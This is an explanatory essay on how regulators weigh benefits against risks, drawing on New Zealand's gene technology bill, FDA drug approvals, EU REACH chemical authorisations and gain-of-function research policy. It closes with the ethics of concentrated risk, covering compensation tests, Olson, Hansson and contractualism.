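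The ministry told the growers that farms in Australia and North America manage to keep modified and unmodified crops apart. It expected certification costs to rise, and thought that producers who earn a premium for being free of modified organisms should pay them. Organic products were only 0.74 percent of New Zealand's exports in 2020, though some other exporters also advertise the country's GM-free status. Whether the growers should pay depends on who had the right to the present arrangement, a question that a regulator who studies only toxicity and weeds would not address.

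Other objections have little to do with how officials count benefits. The campaign group GE-Free NZ wants users to be liable for contamination and objects to having to accept overseas approvals. Labour, the main opposition party before the election, complained that the bill bundled popular medical uses with riskier outdoor ones. Baal points out in *Gene tech law rewrite has a gaping ethics gap* that the bill borrows heavily from Australia's law but has no equivalent of its committee on ethics and community views. She would like New Zealand to bring back something like the Bioethics Council, which it abolished in 2009. The new body would lead public discussion without ruling on individual applications.

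### The bill after the November 2026 election

The government had hoped to pass the bill by the end of 2025. About 15,000 people made submissions on it, most of them opposed. A parliamentary committee nevertheless recommended in October 2025 that the bill proceed, with changes. New Zealand First, one of the three governing parties, withheld its votes. It told RNZ (2025) that the bill was "far too liberal" and that the country should not lightly give up its position as a supplier free of genetic engineering. Act, another governing party, supported liberalisation but objected to a proposed Māori advisory committee.

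Parliament had scheduled a second reading for late July 2026, but the bill does not appear to have passed before the election. In New Zealand, unfinished bills lapse when Parliament dissolves, but the new House can vote to revive them.

The election did not make the bill much easier to pass. According to *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?* (MacManus, 2026), the three governing parties have 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority, and need the support of Opportunity, a centrist party with seven seats, to stay in power. Without New Zealand First, National and Act would have only 60 votes for the bill even with Opportunity, and 65 if Te Pāti Māori joined them. The bill therefore needs New Zealand First, Labour or the Greens, all of which have opposed it as it stands. An agreement with New Zealand First or Labour would probably keep tighter controls on outdoor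 releases, the same releases that the benefit test is said to have prevented.

A separate bill to amend the 1996 act may pass more easily, since most parties voted in May 2026 to send it to a committee. Campaigners oppose it too. In *GMO Release With No Public Notification* (2026), GE-Free NZ objects that officials could approve the release of modified organisms without first notifying the public.

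### When benefits help an application

The 1996 act also covers unmodified foreign species, and the benefit test seems to have helped some of them gain approval. In 2011 officials approved the release of 11 species of dung beetle, which bury manure and so improve pasture. In 2018 the Authority agreed in advance that growers could use the samurai wasp if the brown marmorated stink bug, a serious pest of fruit, ever reached New Zealand. The wasp destroys the pest's eggs but may also attack those of native stink bugs. The Authority accepted that risk because the pest could do so much damage to orchards. A reviewer who considered only the wasp's harm would have had more reason to refuse.

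The wasp had to pass the same tests as a modified ryegrass, under the same precautionary purpose, so the benefit test can't be the whole reason New Zealand has no modified crops. It may still be part of the reason, because everyone could see what the wasp was for, whereas a new grass might need years of trials before anyone knew how useful it was.

Whether counting benefits makes approval easier depends partly on how much harm a large benefit can excuse. If New Zealand's minimum standards allow no more harm than a risk-only regulator would accept, weighing benefits can only reduce the number of approvals. Every organism that passes in New Zealand would also pass the risk-only test, and some that pass the risk-only test would fail in New Zealand for lack of benefit. If the minimum standards allow more harm than a risk-only regulator would, an organism whose harm falls between the two limits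 can pass in New Zealand if it does enough good. The wasp may be an example. It is hard to say which limit is higher in practice, because the laws describe them with words like "significant" and "managed".

Comparing the two countries can't settle how much the benefit test matters, because the comparison covers only a couple of dozen approvals and the countries differ in climate, market size, court rulings and exports. It does show that a country can count benefits for decades and still approve very little. Passing the bill would not isolate the test's effect either, because it would drop the test and at the same time exempt some gene editing, remove the councils' power to restrict modified organisms and make use of overseas approvals. If approvals then rose, it would be hard to tell which change was responsible, as it is with the 2016 amendments to TSCA. New Zealand could learn more by first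 dropping the requirement for economic evidence for low-risk organisms only, and leaving the other rules unchanged for a few years.

It could also make evidence of benefits optional. The regulator would approve any organism with a harm below T without asking what it was for. If the harm was from T up to the limit M, the applicant could still win approval by showing that the benefits outweighed it. No applicant would do worse than under a risk-only test, and some would do better. Some people the ministry consulted suggested a similar rule, which would consider benefits only for high-risk organisms that would have a large effect on the economy. The organic growers would still object, because they can lose customers over a grass that is harmless to people and wildlife.

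## Whether benefits can be measured as reliably as risks

New Zealand's ministry complained that companies can seldom prove a product's benefits before anyone has used it. This is much less true of medicines than of industrial chemicals, and most true of research whose benefit is knowledge that somebody may use one day. If it were true in every field, there would be little point in accepting a higher risk in return for a proven benefit.

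Even a rough estimate of benefit can be as reliable as an estimate of risk, because estimates of risk aren't very reliable. For example, nobody has counted the cancers that a solvent causes at the doses workers now breathe, so the estimate of that risk rests on extrapolation and an assumed exposure.

### Medicines

In a randomised trial, doctors give a new drug to some patients, chosen at random, and a placebo or the standard treatment to the others. The second group provides a baseline that researchers can observe, whereas reviewers of railways and crops have to forecast theirs. The researchers also count benefits and harms in the same people over the same months. The method works just as well for a surgical technique or an AI system that reads scans.

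US law requires a company to show by "substantial evidence" that a drug does what the company says it does. The drug must also be safe. Because every drug can harm somebody, FDA treats a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks, according to the agency's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023).

The FDA's drug reviewers record their reasoning in a grid. It covers the disease and its severity, the treatments patients already have, the drug's benefits, and its risks and any ways to reduce them. For each of these, reviewers write the evidence and its gaps in one column and their conclusions in another. They then explain whether the benefits outweigh the risks, without having to convert them into a common unit or calculate a net benefit.

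The agency adopted the grid in the 2010s, but an older decision shows what goes into it. Multiple sclerosis damages the nerves and disables many patients by middle age. The drugs available in the early 2000s cut relapses by about a third. In the main trial of a new drug, natalizumab, patients taking it had 0.23 relapses a year, compared with 0.73 on placebo, a cut of about two-thirds. FDA approved it in November 2004. Three months later its makers withdrew it because trial patients had developed PML, a rare brain infection that is often fatal. Investigators confirmed three cases among about 3,100 patients, who had taken the drug for 18 months on average. In 2006, after patients pleaded for its return, FDA let the makers sell it again, but only to registered patients whose doctors check them regularly for signs of infection.

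On those figures, treating 1,000 patients for 18 months prevents about 750 relapses and causes one case of PML, a brain infection. Both estimates are good by the standards of other fields of regulation, but a trial can't show whether preventing the relapses is worth causing the infection. The FDA relies on its own judgement for that, and increasingly on data about what patients would accept. It tolerates more risk and uncertainty when a disease is serious and has no good treatment, and much less when healthy people would take the drug to prevent disease.

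The benefit in this case was easier to measure than the risk. Relapses are common, so a few hundred patients are enough to show a difference. Detecting rare harms takes far more people. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 (statisticians divide 3 by the number of patients to get a 95 percent upper limit). Companies usually test a drug on a few thousand people before it goes on sale, so some serious harms are bound to turn up afterwards.

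Drug trials measure some benefits and risks badly. The patients in them are often younger and have fewer other illnesses than the people who will take the drug, and a two-year trial can't show whether a benefit lasts for ten years. For opioid painkillers, the FDA also considers overdoses among people who never had a prescription, which a trial in patients with pain can't count.

The developer also runs most of the trials. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues reviewed 74 antidepressant trials that companies had registered with FDA. The agency had judged 38 of them positive, or about half. Journals had published 51 of the 74, and 48 of those looked positive, because companies had left most of the disappointing trials unpublished and presented others as successes. This misled doctors who relied on journals, even though the measurements published there were as objective as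 the ones FDA had. FDA wasn't misled because it gets the results of every registered trial and has its own statisticians analyze the data.

### How strong the proof of a benefit should be

A useless drug can look good in a trial by chance. The FDA normally expects a result so strong that a useless drug would produce it only 2.5 percent of the time. That figure doesn't depend on the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what it would be if it varied by disease. An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), describes the method in detail.

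They put a cost on each error, in health rather than money, on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects, which they put at 0.07 a person, using American data on harm from medical treatment. Refusing a good drug leaves patients with the disease. They measured how bad that is as

(D + Y)/(D + N),

where D is the number of people the disease kills in a year, N is the number living with it, and Y is N weighted by how disabling the disease is. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, because many men live with prostate cancer for years.

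Suppose FDA approves a drug if its trial score is above some bar, λ. A useless drug scores 0 on average and a good one scores d, which grows with the size of the trial, and chance scatters the scores around those averages with a standard deviation of 1. Let r be the cost of refusing a good drug divided by the cost of approving a useless one. If half the drugs that reach a trial work, then for a trial of a given size the expected cost is lowest when

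λ = d/2 − ln(r)/d.

When the two errors are equally bad, r is 1 and the bar is halfway between the two averages. For pancreatic cancer, r is about 10. In the trial that Montazerhodjat and Lo found best, with 1,027 patients in each group, d is about 2.8 and the bar drops to 0.6, which a useless drug would clear by luck more than a quarter of the time. For prostate cancer, r is about 0.7, the best trial has 2,414 patients in each group, and the bar rises to 2.25, which a useless drug would clear 1.2 percent of the time. Isakov and colleagues put the chance of a useless drug clearing the bar at 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

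The 27.9 percent figure for pancreatic cancer depends on a very generous estimate of the benefit. The calculation counts the whole burden of the disease as the harm of refusing a good drug, as if the drug were a cure, but the drug it models has a small effect. If the drug removed only a tenth of the burden, r would be about 1, and the best rate of false approvals in a trial of the same size would be about 8 percent. If only one in five of the drugs reaching such trials worked, instead of half, the rate would fall from 27.9 to about 14 percent. With both changes, it would be about 3 percent, close to what the FDA already uses.

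A deadlier disease justifies accepting weaker proof, but how much weaker depends on how much good the drug would do if it worked, which is hard to know before the trial. Reviewers therefore have to guess at the size of the benefit when they decide how much proof to ask for, even if the trial later measures it well.

FDA doesn't use this formula, but it is more flexible in other ways, such as accepting small trials for rare diseases. It has also drafted guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence to estimate the probability that a drug works. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, expresses some disappointment that the first approach the draft offers for designing such a trial is to calibrate it to the rate of false approvals.

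### Chemicals in the European Union

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, requires an estimate of what Europe would be like without a company's solvent, although no company runs a trial to find this out. The EU keeps a list of substances of very high concern, such as those that cause cancer or harm fertility, and after a cut-off date nobody may use a listed substance without an authorisation. The list had 54 entries at the end of 2020.

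If a company shows that it adequately controls the risk from using a substance, the European Commission must authorise that use. Companies can rarely show this for substances that cause cancer, because most have no known safe dose. Article 60(4) then allows the Commission to authorise the use only if the company shows that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk to health or the environment, and that there is no suitable alternative.

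Two committees at the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) examine each application and advise the Commission, which decides together with the member states. The Committee for Risk Assessment checks how many people would be exposed to the substance and how many would get cancer. The Committee for Socio-economic Analysis checks the alternatives and the benefits. It also multiplies the expected number of cancers by what people say they would pay to avoid one, and compares the result with the benefits.

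ECHA's *Socio-economic impacts of REACH authorisations* (2021) adds up the results for substances that cause cancer or harm reproduction. Continuing to use them was worth €8.7 billion a year and did €0.5 billion a year of harm to health, so the benefits were almost 20 times the risks. Nearly all of both totals comes from hexavalent chromium compounds, which companies use mainly to plate and protect metal. The harm corresponds to at most about 124 deaths a year, valued at €3.8 million each.

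The committees recommended letting applicants continue for an average of 8.8 years before a new review, compared with the 11.5 years applicants had requested. They shortened the period if an applicant had not shown that alternatives would remain unavailable, or if its estimates were poor. This is a sensible way to handle a doubtful benefit, since a company that has overstated it faces review sooner.

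### Whose figures they are

Applicants claimed benefits of €41.4 billion a year for the cancer-causing substances, while the socio-economic committee's figure was about a fifth of that. The applicants put the health risk at €423 million a year and the committees put it at €470 million, a difference of only 11 percent.

Part of the agreement on risk is built in, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that risks are easier to measure than benefits. ECHA had published the dose-response curves for particular substances and the money value of each illness, so applicants and committees were mostly putting similar numbers into the same formula. The exposure estimates used in that formula can be quite wrong. Several applications for chromium plating assumed that workers were exposed to 2 micrograms per cubic metre of air, while measurements in several countries suggested about 1 in many workshops.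 For octylphenol ethoxylates, a group of detergent-like chemicals, applicants' estimates of emissions totalled 8.6 tonnes a year, while the EU's register of pollutants showed the equivalent of about 1 tonne.

Applicants had no equivalent formula for benefits, and they made errors that favoured them. Some counted lost sales instead of lost profits. Suppose a plating company sells €50 million of work a year and makes a profit of €5 million. If it has to stop, its customers will go elsewhere, and rivals might earn €4 million of extra profit. In that case society loses €1 million of profit a year, plus any losses to customers from higher prices or worse plating and to workers while they look for new jobs. An applicant who reports the €50 million of sales as the loss to society greatly exaggerates it. Many applicants ignored the gains to competitors, but some also left out losses to customers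 and workers, although including them would have helped their case.

ECHA has started to standardise some of the ways it measures benefits, as it did for risks. Since 2021 its socio-economic committee's rule of thumb has been to count a refused applicant's lost profits for only a few years, on the theory that other businesses would soon put the money and equipment to use.

ECHA warns against treating its committee's total as the true benefit, because the committee noted effects that applicants had left out or got wrong but didn't recalculate them. The total could be far off without changing the overall result, since the benefits would have to be about 18 times too high before the risks outweighed them. Errors matter more for individual uses. For MOCA, a hardener for plastics, the committees put the benefit at only four times the harm, so an exaggeration like the one they had found elsewhere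 would have been enough to reverse the result. They recommended 4 years for MOCA instead of the 12 the applicant wanted.

Sometimes nobody can measure the risk. The octylphenol and nonylphenol ethoxylates used in laboratory diagnostic tests break down into chemicals that disrupt the hormones of fish. The risk committee could not work out a safe level in water or say how many fish were affected, so it and a second committee compared the benefits with emissions instead. They found benefits of €6.1 billion a year for about 10 tonnes of emissions, or €0.6 million per kilogram. This ratio helps to rank uses, but it can't show whether the tests are worth the damage.

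### What the critics say

ClientEarth's *Socio-economic assessment and REACH authorisation* (2021) makes the fullest case against these assessments. ClientEarth is an environmental law charity that has taken the Commission to court over REACH, so it is no more neutral than the applicants. However, readers can check much of what it reports.

Its main criticism is that the applicant supplies nearly all the evidence. The socio-economic committee may use only information from the applicant or the public consultation, and competitors who sell alternatives seldom take part. Applicants describe their own losses in detail and leave out other effects on society. For example, Viega, which makes plumbing parts, gave a full account of what a refusal would do to its business and left the section on those other effects blank. A company's losses are a poor guide to society's when a competitor can make the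 same pipe fitting, although losing a factory does affect people.

ClientEarth also objects to the baseline, which is continued use of the substance. Some member states had wanted the baseline to be a Europe that had stopped using it. The choice affects which effects people remember to record, even though in principle the difference between using a chemical and not using it is the same from either baseline. If the starting point is a working factory, a refusal looks like a list of losses, and nobody has the job of estimating the profits of a company whose safer coating would have replaced the old one.

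The first reviews of expiring authorisations give this objection some support. For the first 24 authorisations to come up for review, companies had originally applied to use 19,000 tonnes of the substances a year. When they reapplied, the total had fallen by about 97 percent, because companies had found substitutes or at least stopped using the substances. The yearly loss from an immediate ban may still have been as large as applicants said, but an applicant who multiplied that loss by 12 years was probably counting several years in which it wouldn't have needed the chemical anyway.

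The EU's courts have pushed the Commission to check more for itself. In February 2021 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of an authorisation for lead chromate pigments, which are used in road-marking and other paints. Sweden had brought the case because other pigments were already on sale. The court held that the Commission must also consider relevant information that the applicant did not submit. In 2023 the European Parliament won the annulment of much of a very broad authorisation for chromium trioxide, partly because of gaps in the evidence about workers' exposure and about alternatives. Neither ruling depended much on the size of the benefits. A judge can more easily check whether a substitute is on sale than whether a benefit is worth €50 million or €10 million.

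### Essential uses and the stalled reform

Some critics want to classify these benefits instead of measuring them. In 1992 the countries in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, agreed to exempt a use of a banned substance only if it had no acceptable alternative and was either necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society. Asthma inhalers qualified for many years. In 2024 the European Commission published similar criteria for "essential use" of the most harmful chemicals. ClientEarth proposes a similar approach for REACH. It would drop the current form of socio-economic analysis and ask whether the chemical's function is critical as part of the search for alternatives.

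An essential-use test would save a lot of work (applicants told ECHA that they spent about €200,000 per use), and its yes-or-no answer would leave applicants no benefit figure to inflate. But the test ignores how much harm there is. Grohe, which makes bathroom taps, valued the cancer risk from one of its uses of chromium trioxide at €7,099 and the cost of closing and moving the plant at €183 million. At €3.8 million a life, €7,099 is about a 1 in 500 chance of one death. A shiny finish on taps is hardly critical for the functioning of society, so the test would probably force Grohe to stop that use, whether or not the €183 million estimate is accurate.

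The classification seems most useful where measurement fails, as with the chemicals that disrupt fish hormones. There it at least allows diagnostic tests and rules out clay pigeons made with coal-tar pitch, for which alternatives already exist. Calculation is a better guide when the benefits and risks are both known to within a factor of five or so and the ratio between them is 25,000 to 1.

A general reform of REACH isn't coming soon. The Commission promised a full revision in 2020, but its Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a first version in September 2025. In April 2026 the commissioner responsible told the European Parliament that there would be no proposal, and changes to the authorisation procedure no longer appear to be under consideration (National Law Review, *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH*, 2026). The Commission explained that industry needs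 certainty (Ranger, *EU REACH regulation*, 2026).

The Commission plans to replace applications to use hexavalent chromium with an EU-wide restriction. So many applications arrived that they overwhelmed ECHA's committees and delayed decisions, according to Freyr Solutions' *European Commission (EC) advanced restriction of chromium(VI) substances under REACH regulation*. The restriction would cover thirteen compounds, and a public consultation over the summer invited companies to submit technical and economic evidence (EU Chemicals Platform, *Public consultation opens on a proposed EU restriction of hexavalent chromium*, 2026). In December 2026 ECHA published its committees' opinions supporting the restriction (Szombathy, *ECHA publishes opinion on chromium(VI) restriction proposal*, 2026). Under a restriction, ECHA writes the analysis for a whole industry and companies comment on it. That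 should reduce the exaggeration, though ECHA knows less than a plating company about what plating is worth.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Some virologists alter viruses in ways that could make them spread more easily or cause worse disease, to learn what to watch for in nature. If an altered virus escaped, it could start a pandemic. The US government stopped funding such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses in October 2014, after two research groups had produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that spread between ferrets and several accidents had happened in American government laboratories. It then paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits.

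Gryphon finished its assessment in 2016. It modelled the risk in great detail, but concluded that data on laboratory accidents were too poor to predict how often an accident would infect someone. It therefore mostly estimated how much riskier an altered virus would be than a natural one, and found that only a few kinds of change added much risk.

It produced no such estimate for the benefits. Its staff read the scientific literature and interviewed researchers, health officials and people in industry, then described what each type of work had contributed, whether it had any use yet, and whether a safer method could have given the same answer. Helping vaccine viruses grow faster was one of the clearer benefits, since a manufacturer can count the extra doses. But for much of the work, the expected benefit was better surveillance or understanding of wild viruses, and people disagreed about how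 much either would help in a pandemic. The experts best able to judge were often people who did this research, so their judgments risked the same bias as applicants' figures under REACH.

A hypothetical example shows why Gryphon had so little to calculate with. Suppose a type of virus has a 2 percent chance of causing a pandemic in the next 20 years, an experiment has a 5 percent chance of changing how health officials respond, and the changed response would save a million lives. Suppose also that there is a 50 percent chance that a safer study would have taught officials the same thing. The expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.05 × 1,000,000 × 0.5, or 500 lives. But nobody knows the first three numbers to within a factor of ten. If all three are ten times too high, the benefit is half a life, and if all three are ten times too low, it is 500,000 lives.

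Estimates of the risk vary even more. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the public health expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that one laboratory working for a year on a dangerous, transmissible flu virus had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic, with an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, replied that, given his laboratory's precautions, this would happen less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 3 million. In this field, then, neither the benefits nor the risks can be estimated reliably enough to subtract one from the other.

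The government's biosecurity advisers reported in May 2016 that only a small share of the research needed extra review. They advised funding those projects only if the benefits justified the risks and no safer method would work as well. The health department adopted similar criteria in December 2017, and funding resumed. In practice, the condition about safer methods probably affects decisions more than weighing benefits against risks does, because a panel of scientists can discuss whether another experiment would answer the same question without guessing how many lives the answer will save. Courts applying REACH likewise ask about substitute pigments.

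A broader policy requiring research institutions to assess both risks and benefits was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to replace it. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to write a new policy and required agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until then. It defines that research by what an experiment might do to a pathogen and how serious the consequences could be, without considering benefits. Funding decisions under the suspension are therefore close to a risk-only review. Such a review is easier to apply when nobody can quantify the benefits, but it blocks a vaccine project as readily as an experiment with little expected benefit if both fall within the definition.

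### What makes a benefit measurable

A benefit is easiest to measure when it comes soon, when it goes to people researchers can follow, and when those people can be compared with a group that went without it. A drug that prevents relapses within a year meets all three conditions. A plating chemical has no comparison group, but its benefits soon appear as profits, prices and jobs that accountants can trace, so the figures are poor mainly because of who prepares them. The benefits of knowledge about viruses meet none of the conditions, and an unbiased assessor would struggle to measure them nearly as much as a biased one.

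A benefit stated in money has not necessarily been measured. The €41.4 billion in benefits that applicants claimed under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, looks more exact than the grid in which FDA reviewers explain their judgments in words, but the grid is based on trials.

Forecasts can also be checked later, and the results help in judging new ones. In 2005 Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues compared forecasts with actual traffic for 210 transport projects. Railway forecasts were about twice the actual passenger numbers. Road forecasts were often wrong too, but were more evenly split between too high and too low. Both kinds of forecast use similar arithmetic, so the difference probably has more to do with railway promoters, who must compete with other projects for public money.

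Once reviewers know how much applicants usually exaggerate, they can correct for it. Since 2003 the British Treasury has told officials to adjust the costs and benefits of public projects for optimism, using the record of similar projects. If a chemicals regulator likewise divided the benefits applicants claimed by five, applicants who expected this would inflate their claims to compensate. It would be better to make developers predict a benefit that can be checked in three years, such as the number of passengers, tonnes of a chemical used or smokers who have quit, and to make renewal of approval depend on the result.

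Temporary permits don't work for an organism that spreads or a virus that escapes, because the harm would outlast the permit. They also let reviewers compare forecasts with outcomes only for the products they approve, so reviewers have little chance to find out how many of their refusals were mistaken.

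## When benefits are spread widely and risks fall on a few

Even a perfect forecast of total benefits and harms would not show who gets them. In the European chemicals figures, the benefits were almost 20 times the harm, but workers in the plating shops get cancers while much of the benefit goes to shareholders and customers.

In a hypothetical example, a new plant would make a disinfectant for the drinking water of ten million people. The disinfectant would lower each person's yearly chance of dying by one in a million, saving 10 lives a year. The plant's fumes would raise the yearly chance of dying by 1 in 250 for each of the thousand people who live next to the site, killing 4 of them a year.

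### One plant under different rules

A reviewer who subtracts the 4 deaths caused each year from the 10 prevented gets a net gain of 6 lives and approves the plant. The reviewer would reach the same answer if the 4 deaths fell at random among the ten million.

A reviewer who applies an individual risk limit rejects a technology that puts too much risk on a few people, however widely its benefits are spread. The best-known British limits come from *Reducing risks, protecting people*, a guide by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work. HSE generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers. For members of the public who have to bear a risk for the good of society, the limit is 1 in 10,000. Below about 1 in a million, HSE usually asks for no further reduction. Between those levels, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until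 the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the safety gained. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces this scheme to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. The UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP* proposes the same individual limits for rocket launches.

A 1 in 250 risk to the neighbours would be 40 times the limit for the public and four times the limit for workers. The plant would be unacceptable under these limits even if it saved 10,000 lives elsewhere.

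A risk that falls on a few people is often cheap to remove because there are few people to protect, so this can be less wasteful than it sounds. Government economists in the United States value a life saved at roughly $10 million, called the value of a statistical life. They estimate it mostly from wages. If workers want about $1,000 a year extra to take a job with an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of death, then 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for one expected death. At that value, 4 deaths a year are a loss of $40 million. If the thousand neighbours live in 400 houses worth $300,000 each, the developer could buy every house for $120 million, and the deaths avoided would be worth that much to society within three years. But if the neighbours won't sell and nobody can clean up the fumes, the limit results in 6 more deaths a year.

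A limit on individual risk also doesn't account for how many people bear that risk. A taller chimney might spread the same fumes over 100,000 people and give each of them a 1 in 25,000 risk of dying each year. Four people would still die every year, but the plant would now be within the limit.

Another option is to count a neighbour's death more heavily than a life saved. The plant would be rejected if each neighbour's death counted for more than 2.5 lives saved, since 4 × 2.5 is 10. Someone who thinks causing one death is as bad as failing to prevent three would therefore refuse this plant but approve the product that prevents 50 deaths and causes 5. Even without this weighting, the plant would do no net good if the developer had overstated the lives saved by a factor of 2.5, and some developers' forecasts have been inflated by much more.

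### Whether the winners could pay the losers

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed the compensation test, under which a change counts as an improvement if the winners could pay the losers in full and still gain. Each neighbour of the plant loses 1/250 of $10 million, or $40,000 a year, while each of the ten million people who benefit gains $10. If each of those people paid $4, the neighbours would receive their full $40 million and each payer would still be $6 ahead, so the plant passes the test.

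However, nobody has to hand over the $4. If the gainers do pay, everyone is better off and the decision is easy to defend. If they don't, the neighbours are left worse off, even though the gainers could have compensated them.

The $40,000 may also be too low. It is 40 times the price of a 1 in 10,000 risk, and people who would take that risk for $1,000 might not take one 40 times larger for any sum they were likely to be offered. If each neighbour wanted more than $100,000 a year, the total would exceed the gainers' combined $100 million and the plant would fail the test, so an error of a factor of 2.5 would again reverse the verdict.

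Hicks answered the complaint about unpaid compensation by arguing that a society that always follows the test will carry out many projects with different losers, so nearly everyone will eventually come out ahead. The arithmetic supports him if a lottery picks the sites. Each of the ten million people then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of living beside the plant, which adds 0.4 in a million to their risk of death, while the disinfectant reduces it by 1 in a million, so everyone's overall risk is lower before the lottery is held.

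Losses don't even out if the same people bear them every time. Developers look for cheap land rather than picking sites at random, and the people who live near cheap land are often poor. In 1983 the audit office of the US Congress looked at four hazardous-waste landfills in eight southeastern states and found that three of the four host communities were mostly Black.

### Why the few organise and the many do not

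The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups with more at stake in total. If reviewers refused the plant, the ten million gainers would lose $100 million a year, but each would lose only $10. For most people that is too little to justify spending an hour writing to an official, especially since they would benefit just as much if others wrote. The neighbours stand to lose $40 million in total, but that averages $40,000 each, which makes it worth taking days off work to attend hearings. If each gives $1,000, they can spend a million dollars on lawyers.

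This predicts that reviewers will hear mostly from neighbours and refuse too many plants. It fits airports and landfills fairly well. But the people who benefit often have allies in the developers, who are also few and have a lot at stake. The neighbours also have to know about the risk before they can organise. People who breathed asbestos at work in the 1950s had far more than $10 at stake, but most did not find out until decades later.

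Compensation is also rare partly because each of the many has so little at stake. The ten million people would hardly notice paying $4 each, but nobody represents them in a negotiation with the neighbours, and the developer has no reason to pay on their behalf unless the law requires it or the developer can add the cost to the price of the disinfectant. A government could raise the money through taxes, but it would then have to decide who counts as a neighbour. People just outside the line would object, and others might move in to collect the payments.

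Paying only the victims would avoid most of that, but often nobody can tell who they are. In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson (2000) compares three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to 5 of 1,000 exposed people. One causes a liver cancer that almost nobody else gets, so the victims are obvious. Another raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0 to 10.5 percent. The last raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0 to 1.5 percent, so about 15 people would have it, 10 of them would have been ill anyway, and no doctor could say which. Each of the 15 has a one-in-three chance of being a victim of the chemical, so a court that asks whether the chemical more likely than not caused the illness would turn them all down, including the 5 whose leukaemia it did cause.

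### Adding people up or answering to each of them

Sven Ove Hansson, the Swedish philosopher who devised that comparison, thinks the mistake comes earlier, when analysts add up benefits and risks that fall on different people. He gives the example of a polluting factory whose economic advantages to Sweden outweigh the total harm to health, but whose neighbors bear all the harm and get only a small share of the money. He also points out that most economists are reluctant to call it an improvement to take money from a rich person to help a poor one, because that means comparing one person's gain with another's loss. He finds standard risk analysis inconsistent with this, since it lets a rich person's gain justify exposing a poor person to a risk.

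Hansson would give everyone a presumptive right not to be put at risk by others. Barring exceptional cases, only the person's own interest could override it. A reviewer would then have to justify exposing a particular neighbour, Ms Smith, instead of showing that the risk is acceptable in general. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) turns this into a procedure that starts by recording who is exposed to the risk, who benefits and who decides. The plant's neighbours are exposed but neither benefit nor decide, and the procedure is meant to identify combinations of roles like theirs.

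Taken strictly, such a right would raise Nozick's problem and forbid driving. Elsewhere Hansson has allowed risks within a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the exposed person overall. Drivers endanger pedestrians, but pedestrians also ride in cars and eat food that lorries deliver, so they can accept traffic. The plant's neighbours could accept the fumes on the same grounds only if other people bore comparable risks for their benefit, and 1 in 250 a year is a high risk to match.

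T.M. Scanlon raised a similar objection to adding up benefits and harms across people in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his contractualist view, an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person can object only on their own behalf, and the strongest single objection decides the matter. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of a man called Bob, whom we could kill to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Bob's objection to dying is far stronger than any one person's objection to being uncomfortable, so on this view killing him is wrong however many people it would spare.

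Risk is harder for contractualists, because they disagree about whether to assess people's objections before or after anyone knows who will be hurt. In a case that Endörfer takes from the earlier literature, ten million people live under flight paths and never fly. Debris falling from aircraft gives each of them a one-in-a-million chance of severe injury over a lifetime, so about ten will be hurt. Beforehand (*ex ante*), each of them can object only to a tiny risk, while travellers would lose a good deal without air travel, so flying is allowed. Afterwards (*ex post*), someone who has lost an arm has a stronger objection than any traveller who would have missed a holiday. Flying would then be wrong, and so would many other ordinary activities that put people at risk.

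The two views may reverse their verdicts on the disinfectant plant. Beforehand, each neighbour faces a 1 in 250 risk of death, which is 4,000 times the benefit to anyone who gains, so the neighbour's objection wins and opening the plant is wrong. Afterwards, the comparison is between 4 neighbours who die if the plant opens and 10 water-drinkers who die if it doesn't. Each of them loses their life, so their objections are equally strong. Scanlon thinks the number of people on each side can break such a tie, which would favour the ten. He could still reject the plant by arguing that poisoning people is worse than failing to save them, but his verdict would then depend on that distinction rather than on how much each person loses.

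Johann Frick is one of the main defenders of the *ex ante* view, which he sets out in *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). In one of his cases, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save all of them but leave each with a limp. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. About a thousand children would die with the second vaccine, but it is a good bet for every child, so Frick thinks choosing it is permissible. He reaches this result without adding one child's benefits to another's.

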